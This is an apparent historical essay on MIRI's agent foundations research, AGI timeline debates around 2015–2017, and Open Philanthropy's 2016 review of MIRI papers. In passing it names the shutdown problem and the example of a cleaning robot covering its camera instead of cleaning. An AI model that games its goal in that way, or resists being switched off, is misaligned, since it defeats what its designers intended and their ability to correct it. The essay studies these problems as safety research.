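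Soares and Fallenstein do not include a date for AGI among their premises, which a reader could accept while expecting AGI in 2030 or in 2100. They assume that people should understand alignment well before they decide how to design a smarter-than-human system, and they think researchers can make progress now. They also assume that people may not develop the theory by default, because a method of reasoning known to be faulty could still be good enough to build such a system.

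The date still matters a little. If AGI were known to be a century away, a five-year delay would do little harm, and if it were known to be three years away, a new theory would come too late. Starting "as soon as possible" makes the most sense for someone who sees a real chance of AGI arriving soon enough to make delay harmful and a real chance of it arriving late enough for the theory to be ready. Someone who doesn't know the date is usually in that position. The agenda's argument therefore depends more on uncertainty about the date than on the date being late.

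The argument also supports alignment research of any sort. Soares and Fallenstein end their agenda by calling for a significant effort "regardless of whether research efforts follow the path laid out in this document". They chose foundations for a separate reason. Without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, they wrote, it is difficult or impossible to begin most of the work of aligning real ones, so they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. That reason weakens once researchers think they know roughly what the first such systems will look like.

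### How long would the theory take?

MIRI discussed its research in terms of years but never had to commit to a total. In 2015 Soares named five big open problems, including reasoning under logical uncertainty and making the best decision given a model of the world, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The logical induction result came the following year. In a question-and-answer session that October, MIRI (2016) counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, or maybe three. Soares said he would have lost confidence in the approach without results of that calibre within the five years.

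He had another target, set in 2015, which he called very ambitious. According to MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraising post, it was to develop by 2020 a version of AIXI that could reason about a world containing itself. That would have achieved a large part of the agenda's aims. In April 2017 MIRI was preparing an explanation of why alignment might need "a major multi-year investment of research effort in the near future", and why an investment on that scale might be nearly enough.

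MIRI would hardly have set a target of 2020 if it thought its programme needed thirty years, but these targets were only for parts of a theory. Soares said in the same October session that logical induction was one step on a path and not a tool for aligning actual AI systems. Somebody would still have had to finish the theory, turn it into engineering and persuade the laboratories to use it. MIRI gave no schedule for those stages, which could easily have taken longer than the mathematics.

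### The 2016 agenda for machine learning

By 2016, rapid improvement in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, had given the field a plausible picture of how AGI might be built. In that autumn's fundraising post, Soares wrote that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150. He added that progress would probably speed up as systems approached human ability, leaving little time to change research direction "once the finish line is in sight". He was again arguing from uncertainty about the date, but the expected speed-up gave him another reason not to wait for better information.

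Soares's hopes for MIRI's main line of work depended on the field changing course. He thought only a small share of possible AGI designs would be alignable, and that the most useful thing another alignment researcher could do was help make sure the first AGI was one of them. MIRI therefore wanted to seed the field with ideas, so that when developers built general reasoning machines, they would have more understandable techniques to choose from than those of 2016. Soares presented this as a sketch of how things might go well, and said MIRI also prioritised research for "less optimistic scenarios".

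A reader said he had never seen any such research and asked for an example. A member of staff pointed to the new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Jessica Taylor had written with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The staff member said it was based on a "relatively pessimistic" scenario in which there might not be much time before AGI, and AGI might rest on technology not much more principled than the deep learning of the day. This reply is some of the best evidence about what agent foundations presupposed, because it shows that MIRI's staff accepted that AGI could come soon through deep learning, but counted this as the bad case and wrote a separate agenda for it.

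In the October session, somebody asked whether MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's view that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and how its research would help if that happened through scaled-up deep learning. Taylor, who led the new programme, said she did share that view. In designing the agenda, she and her colleagues had asked what research they would do if they knew that AGI technology would exist in about 20 years and would be qualitatively similar to deep learning. Much of the agenda dealt with systems that carry out limited tasks and, for example, do not improve themselves.

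One of its topics was how to give a system goals about its surroundings and not just its own sensors, so that a cleaning robot, for example, tries to clean the room instead of covering its camera. Another was how to measure a system's impact, so that its designers can discourage large side effects. A third was mild optimisation, which means getting a system to do a job well enough without using every available resource to do it slightly better. The MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute (2016) carried that summer lists all three topics. It also announced that Ryan Carey, a data scientist, was joining the machine learning team that month.

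Taylor was asked why a group with MIRI's interests would work on machine learning when so many other people already did. Her main answer was that the particular topics were neglected. She also argued that if AGI comes soon, people will have done less safety research by then, so each piece of work aimed at that case counts for more. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that the founding of OpenAI had shortened timelines by bringing more money into cutting-edge AI research, so MIRI was putting incrementally more attention into work that would help if AGI came soon.

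At this stage MIRI was splitting its research time between the two agendas. Soares denied that this was a change in strategy and said it was the natural result of hiring researchers with their own views of the problem. MIRI planned to hire for the machine learning side after two recruits for agent foundations arrived.

The arrangement lasted less than a year. By July 2017 Taylor and LaVictoire had both left, so half of the agenda's authors had gone, including its leader. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports their departures and the arrival of four new full-time researchers, and remarks that research priorities had "shifted somewhat". Taylor's interests had already moved by the spring, when she was working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on whether an idealised reasoning procedure could give rise to subagents with goals of their own, a question that MIRI placed closest to its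 older agenda.

The machine learning agenda's topics did survive on paper. In December 2017, MIRI sorted its recent agent foundations work into four categories and put most of the agenda under one of them, robust delegation, which covers how to hand a task to another agent and be able to trust the result. The agenda had begun about 16 months earlier as a separate programme, meant for a different future.

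### April 2017: shorter timelines and no agreed number

The departures came shortly after MIRI announced that it thought AGI was likelier to come soon. In the April update, MIRI said that senior staff had reassessed their views and concluded that shorter timelines were more likely than they had been thinking. It offered four pieces of evidence and said the list was far from exhaustive:

1. AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded, which would probably draw more talented people into it.
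2. Scholars were paying more attention to AGI as an idea, and it was the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory.
3. Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
4. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough.

Most of this concerns how many people were trying and how much money they had. Only the evidence from AlphaGo bears on how hard the problem is. MIRI said that AlphaGo was not a large conceptual advance. But in a few months, a fairly general method with plenty of computing power had gone from unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI concluded that existing techniques ran into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to a task that humans find so difficult, so it lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs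 stood between the AI of the time and human performance in other areas.

In the update, MIRI reported "no consensus among MIRI researchers on how long timelines are". Their aggregated estimate gave medium-to-high probability to nobody having developed AGI by, for example, 2035, then 18 years away. On average, the research staff thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI gave no figures for either. "Medium-to-high" could reasonably mean 50% or 75%, so the implied chance of AGI before 2035 could be anywhere from about a quarter to about a half. The upper end matches the median of 2035 that Muehlhauser had recalled for Yudkowsky four years earlier. Even the lower end is too high for MIRI to have been counting on having decades.

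MIRI said shorter timelines affected both its outreach and its research. If AGI came soon, few important new players would have time to enter the field, so good relations with DeepMind, OpenAI and other existing groups mattered more than broad outreach. Soares handed over much of his administrative and communications work so that he could do more research. Shorter timelines also changed which lines of research would produce useful results in time, and made it more likely that AGI would have features in common with present-day machine learning. MIRI said it had already been making both changes, and was now making them faster and with more confidence.

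Soares's forecasts for the year suggest that the machine learning agenda would not gain from this. He scored each topic's expected progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Topic | 2015 result | 2016 result | Soares's prediction for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a more capable successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
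| Tolerance of human error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI classed most of the work on the machine learning agenda under the last two rows, which have the lowest scores throughout. Progress on error tolerance also fell short of Soares's predictions, which were 3 in both 2015 and 2016. For trusting a successor, he predicted a 1 in 2016 and the score was 4. MIRI gave these scores itself, and the agenda was only a few months old in 2016, so they are weak evidence of the agenda's merits. They do help explain why MIRI kept working where it was getting results, even though its staff had just concluded that this work was less likely to be useful in time.

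The forecasts cover only research that MIRI meant to publish, so they leave out its main response to shorter timelines. That response was to explore "some new safety research directions" that it would keep private until at least late 2017. One of its reasons for not publishing was that doing so might slightly speed up AGI, which would leave less time for alignment research.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, set out the argument from ignorance at much greater length. It began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors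 who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. People don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while checking the others, who also appear calm.

A fire alarm solves this problem by letting everyone know at once that they can leave without looking foolish, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under the door. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

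Yudkowsky applied this to people who say that AGI is too far off for useful safety work. He argued that they are in effect proposing to wait for an event that will show everybody it is time to start, and that no such event will come. He borrowed the AI researcher Stuart Russell's reply that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. He thought that anyone with a real reason to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when, and that people without one were just putting the work off.

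MetaFilter's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's essay, quotes his claim that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists in the field. One commenter objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats the feeling that AGI is distant as a sign that it is near, but Yudkowsky's claim is weaker. If experts have wrongly thought AI was close and other inventions were distant, this suggests that their impressions carry little information in either direction. Such impressions are also unstable. AI researchers in one survey gave 44 years when asked about AI in general terms and 121 when asked about the automation of every occupation.

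A reader of Yudkowsky used a 20-sided die to explain why even a perfectly reasonable forecaster would get no warning. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that produces it. AGI might work similarly if it depends on insights that could come in any year. If the chance is 5% a year, the forecaster always expects to wait 20 more years, even in the final year. Yet there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives within 10 years, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60, and a 21% chance that it takes more than 30.

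The example is too simple, because progress in AI produces evidence that a forecaster can learn from, as MIRI thought it had from AlphaGo. Yudkowsky allowed for this, but in the passage that MIRI quoted in its newsletter, he wrote that after each breakthrough people still won't know how many more are needed. He expected everybody to know roughly what they knew then "until very near the end", so they would have to act on that knowledge or not act at all.

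Readers with quite different timelines could accept this. One woman who worked on applications of AI thought AGI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, but replied that she didn't really disagree about the fire alarm. She also thought that MIRI's and OpenAI's research probably already included work relevant to safety. Another commenter didn't expect a satisfactory solution to alignment within 50 years, so he or she would have wanted serious effort immediately even if everyone knew for certain that superhuman AI was a century away.

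The essay is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky did not think MIRI could rely on having a long time, but poor evidence that he expected AGI within any particular number of years. It also leaves open which research to do. The work it says people could already do includes the 2014 agenda, the machine learning agenda and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere. Its argument for not waiting applies equally to all of them.

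### Time pressure in the December 2017 plan

MIRI came closer to a plan in its December fundraising post, where it worked backwards from a good outcome to what it should do now. It considered the possibility that AGI would carry "a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next few decades". If so, people would have to respond under pressure, and MIRI thought that anyone who tried to settle humanity's long-term future in such a hurry would get it catastrophically wrong. It wanted somebody to end the dangerous period first, so that people would have time to think. It expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this, so an early AGI, with no more ability than the task required, would have to do it.

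The project that built this system would also need a large enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would need to know in detail how the system solved problems, and to have chosen from the start an approach that allowed this. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI afterwards "without long, multi-year delays".

MIRI's research was supposed to help with that early choice of approach, so it had to influence the leading groups before they committed to a design, not just before AGI arrived. If AGI came in 2035 but the main laboratories settled on deep learning in 2020, MIRI would have had three years, not 18. MIRI said in April that AGI was now more likely to resemble present machine learning, which suggests that it thought this kind of commitment was becoming more likely too.

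MIRI did change what it spent money on. It told donors that its view of the strategic landscape had changed, which had led it to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations, and it referred them to Yudkowsky's essay and the April update for its new views. MIRI spent roughly $30 million between 2015 and 2021, about $24 million of it after that post.

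## What did Open Philanthropy's 2016 review find?

In 2016, before it became MIRI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy reviewed five pieces of MIRI's recent work. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agent foundations agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI, compared with other research it might support. Its advisors thought the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (its term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) came within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the work it reviewed.

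### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work on the research agenda. They asked MIRI for results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy also asked MIRI to favour newer staff. A grant would pay for new hires, so it wanted to know what one more researcher was likely to contribute. It had a conflict of interest to avoid as well, because Paul Christiano, one of its reviewers, might have collaborated on older MIRI papers. MIRI sent these five items:

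- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built software that lets a proof-checking system reason about a copy of its own logic.
- *Optimal Predictors* (2015), an unfinished draft in which Vadim Kosoy tried to define the best guess a fast program can make at an answer it can't afford to compute.
- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), in which Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them.
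- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), in which Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor gave a method for predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later.
- The logical induction result, which MIRI had not yet written up and presented in person.

All five items are about highly reliable agent design. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper is about trusting a successor, and the other four are about logical uncertainty.

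Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano (then at Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each paper had two outside reviewers except Fallenstein and Kumar's, which had one because Open Philanthropy struggled to find people with the right background. (That makes seven outside reviews from eight people, a difference that Open Philanthropy doesn't explain.) Logical induction had no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard and reviewed the result.

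The outside reviewers and the advisors had different questions to answer, which Beckstead set out beforehand in an email that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The reviewers were to judge how sound, new and difficult the results were and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning, and Beckstead explicitly left AI risk out of their questions. The advisors were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce AI risk. Open Philanthropy's view of whether the research mattered for safety therefore came from its four advisors and its own staff.

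Dewey spent about 100 hours on that question himself and talked with MIRI staff many times. Once the reviews were complete, Beckstead, Dewey, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to discuss them.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy published nine of the 17 reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They cover the three papers that MIRI had already published. Three of the four advisors agreed to let Open Philanthropy print their reviews without their names. Open Philanthropy describes the reviews of Kosoy's draft as very mixed, but these and the reviews of logical induction remain private.

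Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best. It addressed the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a system from verifying a successor that uses the same logic, though the system can still verify one with a slightly weaker logic. Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL, a logic for proof-checking software, and added assumptions that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. A program that assumes n + 1 of these sets can accept whatever a program that assumes n of them has proved. A self-updating program can therefore approve a new version, which can approve another, until the assumptions run out. The user can choose any n, so the chain can have any finite length.

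The outside reviewer thought this an important milestone, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately and would probably need well under a year. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program, and that Fallenstein and Kumar had not built all the machinery such a program would need.

Neither advisor who reviewed the paper disputed its quality, but neither was excited about it as safety research. One rated it "fairly typical", about as promising as other proposed safety research. This advisor found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety work, but thought the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual". This advisor expected powerful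 AI to reason mainly by rules of thumb, using logic only when it was useful, and thought that if AI did turn out to work by proving theorems, people were "probably on a much longer timeline and it's less urgent".

The advisor thought the paper would matter only if AI came to work very differently, and that such a change would take a long time. The conclusion about urgency is less well supported, because a theory that takes decades to develop may need an early start even if nobody will use it for decades.

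The advisor also suggested easier ways around the obstacle, such as giving each program enough extra axioms for a fixed number of successors, or letting an AI system improve its parts separately. Soares replied that MIRI had tried having a system improve its parts separately and quickly found that it didn't help. He said the extra axioms would work in a sense, but MIRI was not planning to build theorem-proving agents and was using logic as a simple setting in which to study how any reasoner can think about itself. He added that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

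*Inductive Coherence* did worse in the review. A person who can't calculate the 10^100th digit of π would reasonably give a 10% chance that it is 7, and the chances they assign to the ten possible digits should add up to 100%. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that a program can assign mathematical statements probabilities that eventually respect such relations.

One outside reviewer, who was working on a related topic, saw no reason why these particular properties were the right ones and noted that the method's running time is double-exponential. If stage n takes 2^(2^n) steps, the fifth stage takes about 4 billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion. Someone who stops early also probably can't tell how close the current probability is to the final one. The reviewer had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their writers were smart but had "no real computer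 science sensibilities". The reviewer was still enthusiastic about the general area. The other outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't.

Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, but he was less worried about running time. Earlier ideal methods of reasoning were uncomputable, meaning no program could carry them out in any amount of time, so he regarded a method that ran in double-exponential time as progress.

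The advisor whose review is public objected that the paper was about strength, not safety. The advisor argued that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while a system that satisfies the paper's definition could be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing time. The advisor preferred work on existing systems, such as a correction to a popular learning algorithm that had been systematically overoptimistic. But the advisor also noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two notions of good reasoning, and could imagine this leading somewhere more exciting.

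The other notion comes from the paper on delays, which got the harshest reviews. Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions in batches, each much longer than all earlier batches combined. A fair coin decides whether the answers in a batch are all yes or all no, and the forecaster learns the result only when the batch ends. The sensible forecast for a new batch is 50%. But a standard learning method gives the most weight to whichever rule has the best total score so far. After a long batch of yeses, it favors the rule "always say yes" and is badly wrong if the next batch is all noes. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor gave an algorithm that avoids this error, provided that one of the rules available to it already makes the best possible predictions.

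One outside reviewer found problems in the proofs and could not confirm the main result, but suspected the proofs could be fixed. This reviewer also thought it odd, "if not self-defeating", to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited. The other reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Soares agreed with nearly all of this second review. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications to fix it. Soares later told a critic that the proof had taken less than a week.

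An advisor considered the paper unlikely to matter for future systems, but thought logical uncertainty was very interesting and that somebody should explore it. The advisor also accepted one of MIRI's basic arguments, that people can probably make systems safer with a better theory of how those systems work.

MIRI had never rated either paper highly on its own. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations, and the method in the delays paper learns from patterns, such as each digit of π appearing about equally often. The simplest way of doing either prevents the other. MIRI said that studying this conflict had led directly to logical induction, and took that as a sign that the papers were steps in the right direction.

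### Limited progress and little potential

Open Philanthropy wrote that the reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

That is a harsh description, but it covers only part of MIRI's work. According to Soares, MIRI put out ten papers directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured new staff. The selection also left out *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, about agents that can reason about one another, because it didn't meet other criteria for the review. MIRI thought this paper was the most likely to impress outsiders, and a top AI conference published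 it the same year. However, MIRI had put the reviewed items forward as some of its best recent work, so the comparison isn't meaningless.

Open Philanthropy called its judgement about the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some of its advisors thought versions of MIRI's approach could be quite valuable if researchers pursued them effectively. In general, though, the advisors did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from advanced AI. Some thought that solutions would help but that progress would be difficult.

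Open Philanthropy then reported "a strong consensus that this work is especially unlikely to be useful" if transformative AI "is developed within the next 20 years through deep-learning methods". This is narrower than a claim that agent foundations needed more than 20 years, because it depends on both the date and the method. It does not cover transformative AI that arrives in 15 years by some other method, or in 40 years through deep learning.

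It also did not predict that both conditions would hold. Open Philanthropy thought there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If its estimate was close to 10%, and it expected the research to be worthless in those cases and equally valuable in all others, the early cases would reduce the research's expected value by only about a tenth. That is too little to explain most of the low rating, so the advisors must also have doubted that the work would help if AI came later or by another route. The word "especially" fits this reading.

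The published reviews suggest that the advisors thought more about method than about dates. Only one of the four mentions a timeline, in the remark about theorem-proving AI. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* listed several scenarios in which it might be relevant to safety, including AI radically different from what deep learning was leading to, almost unlimited computing power, and a takeoff in which AI improves so quickly that any thinking done in advance is valuable. Such a takeoff could come early or late, so the advisor could imagine theory helping when time was short.

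Soares defended the research without arguing that AI would come late. He thought MIRI and the advisors agreed that, by default, people would build the first smarter-than-human systems without a strong, principled understanding of how they reason. Compared with the advisors, he said, MIRI thought that systems people didn't understand would be harder to align, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first. He had in mind a change as large as the field's move from expert systems, which follow rules that people have written down, to deep learning.

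If Soares was right, MIRI could hope to change one of the two conditions, the method, though that would also take time.

### Why pay anything?

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to the $1.5 million a year that it had considered and rejected. It chose $500,000 to "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which it thought had substantial value but did not endorse enough to meet all its funding needs. It expected to give similar amounts to strong, but not the strongest, academic researchers in the field, though it did not think MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs.

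Open Philanthropy gave money partly because it thought it might have misjudged the research. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and people clearly qualified to assess its research were hard to find. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about MIRI. If the pessimists were wrong, the money could do a lot of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to support the work.

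Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI because it thought doing so would increase the number of people thinking carefully about AI safety, generally without taking them from the top AI laboratories. It valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic and looked for ways standard approaches could fail. It also hoped that MIRI's research might improve, particularly through the machine learning agenda, which was too new for Open Philanthropy to review properly.

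The rest was partly payment for MIRI's past contributions. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values since 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money for that. It had also given early support to two other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Its senior staff had spent several times as long on the review as charities usually spend to earn a "participation grant" from GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Open Philanthropy said that this alone would not justify the full $500,000.

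Few of these reasons depend on when AI will arrive, so the grant is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's timelines. It is hardly evidence that Open Philanthropy expected agent foundations to succeed.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, which had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It worried that Taylor was the only researcher on staff with much hands-on machine learning experience, because it believed safety research was likely to work best alongside cutting-edge machine learning research.

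Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and that it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To renew then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results on machine learning, or some other new benefit. It said it was unlikely to keep renewing beyond two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

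### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares thought reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, unless they talked with MIRI for much longer than they had time for. He also gave probabilities for each paper, using Beckstead's categories of "good", "meh" and "bad". The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with what they wrote.

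| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | one reviewer, strongly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | two reviewers, both unexcited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | two reviewers, both negative |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | not public |

Soares's predictions were roughly right for the two papers by Garrabrant and his colleagues, and he foresaw the complaint that the delays paper ignored obvious simplifications from existing work. But he had given only a 10% chance of a good review to the paper that received one, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect. One reviewer came close to calling it incorrect, though the proofs turned out to be fixable. MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and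 mostly in line with his expectations, and described the criticisms as reasonable.

Unimpressed reviews are weak evidence if reviewers would probably have been unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed 90% of the time if it didn't and 70% of the time if it did. Unimpressed reviews should then lower their estimate only to about 44%. Open Philanthropy took this problem seriously but saw no compelling alternative to the review beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI's staff.

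Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did impress the reviewers, however. Yudkowsky had an explanation for this in an email that Soares printed with his predictions. He thought that a hard-looking proof was a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. Techniques that people could eventually use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and reviewers who hadn't spent five years on the problem would think they could have come up with the techniques themselves. On this view, the most impressive paper is not the most valuable one, and an easy proof is no objection to the result. He may be right, but then it is very hard for an outsider to tell a simple insight from a trivial one until somebody uses it.

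Yudkowsky also used the shutdown problem to illustrate how he expected the work to proceed. People first have to see that giving an AI system an off switch is an open problem. Researchers then solve it for a system with unlimited computing power. "Much later", they find a version that works in practice with the machine learning techniques in use by then. He warned that actual gains in safety "may be a long time coming". This is good evidence that he expected a long delay between the theory and its uses, and it shows that he was thinking about machine learning systems.

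A commenter named Gregory argued on MIRI's autumn fundraising post that the review could hardly have been fairer. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the research, and specialists had read the papers. If this still left a gap in understanding, he wrote, MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more highly, and lost.

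Soares was surprised that Dewey remained unpersuaded, and blamed himself for much of it. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur in advanced AI if its designers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but thought he should have said straight away that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research by working back from particular failures. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI's view was, and Soares discovered they had misunderstood each other in many places.

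There had also been confusion about the papers. Soares had warned Beckstead that they were weak evidence of MIRI's technical output and that even the advisors would need to talk to MIRI to see why they mattered, but he believed Open Philanthropy had taken the warning to apply only to the outside reviewers. These mistakes make the result less damaging, but it still counts against MIRI. If Dewey couldn't find the case convincing after 100 hours and many conversations, researchers at the laboratories, who had much less reason to spend that time, were unlikely to be convinced by it.

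### Were the advisors the right judges?

A critic later complained that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment approaches based on it. By contrast, the critic said, Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted comparable advisors inclined to be sceptical of OpenAI when it later made a grant to that organisation. By then Christiano and Amodei both worked at OpenAI.

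All four advisors judged MIRI's research agenda shortly after publishing one of their own, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with two other researchers. They were not neutral, though they may have written that paper because they had already considered the alternatives and found them less promising.

One reply was that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and gradually shifted towards machine learning, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. The critic responded by listing other people who knew it, including Kosoy, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. But Kosoy and Demski had written papers that were under review, and Benson-Tilsen had written a paper with Soares. The field was so small that most people who understood the research well had worked on it, and many of those who hadn't were doubtful about it.

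The complaint does little to weaken the judgement of MIRI's progress, because outside computer scientists reached similar conclusions. They objected to running time, motivation and proofs, which had nothing to do with whether AI would come through deep learning. The complaint is more relevant to the judgement of the agenda's potential, which depended on the advisors and on Open Philanthropy's staff.

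The consensus about the next 20 years is more reliable than the overall rating because specialists in machine learning were well placed to say whether a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to systems built by deep learning. Their background is more likely to have affected their estimates of the probability that deep learning would produce transformative AI, and the consensus does not include such an estimate.

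## Could a formal theory of agents help if advanced AI came within twenty years?

Dewey thought it probably couldn't. In 2017 he published a detailed criticism of highly reliable agent design, the largest part of MIRI's agenda. He put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. He thought it was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because that AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. Most of the replies from MIRI and its supporters are good reasons to start early or to slow AI down, but much weaker evidence that the theory could be ready and useful within twenty years.

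Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He agreed that AIXI and the other existing formal accounts of reasoning are unsatisfying, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they can describe what it is doing well enough to be confident that it is aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that description. He expected to be wrong about some of this, because his colleagues, Open Philanthropy's advisors and MIRI's staff had disagreed with parts of his draft, and sometimes with one another.

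### No record of fixing real systems

Dewey called MIRI's method a "complete axiomatic approach", in which researchers look for a set of principles that completely describe some aspect of reasoning and are desirable in themselves or lead to desirable properties. He looked for a case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or avoid a problem in a working AI system, and found none. AIXI was then 17 years old, and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside it, dated from the 1960s. Both are very close to what MIRI wanted to produce, so their lack of practical use counts against the programme. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but MIRI was claiming much more for it than that.

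He had other reasons to doubt that the theory would transfer. An exact method may need too much computation to use, and an approximation that is practical to run may lose the properties that made the method attractive. The concepts may also fit badly. Someone could describe a neural network trained to predict its next input as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

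One reader offered a partial counterexample from software. When several processes use the same data at once, they can corrupt it or wait for one another forever. Computer scientists developed temporal logic to state exactly what such a system must do, for example that any process that asks for a resource eventually gets it. Engineers use the logic to check one set of requirements, not to describe the whole program, and MIRI's theory might do the same for part of an AI system. Dewey called the comparison interesting. The comparison works best, though, for software whose parts people have written and can name, and a trained neural network has few such parts.

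Dewey also suggested testing the theory on existing systems, which would not require waiting for AGI. AlphaGo, for example, has to judge positions without enough time to search everything that could follow, so in a sense it reasons under logical uncertainty. He wondered whether MIRI's work could explain how systems like it might fail. He said attempts of this kind were the most likely way for him to become more optimistic.

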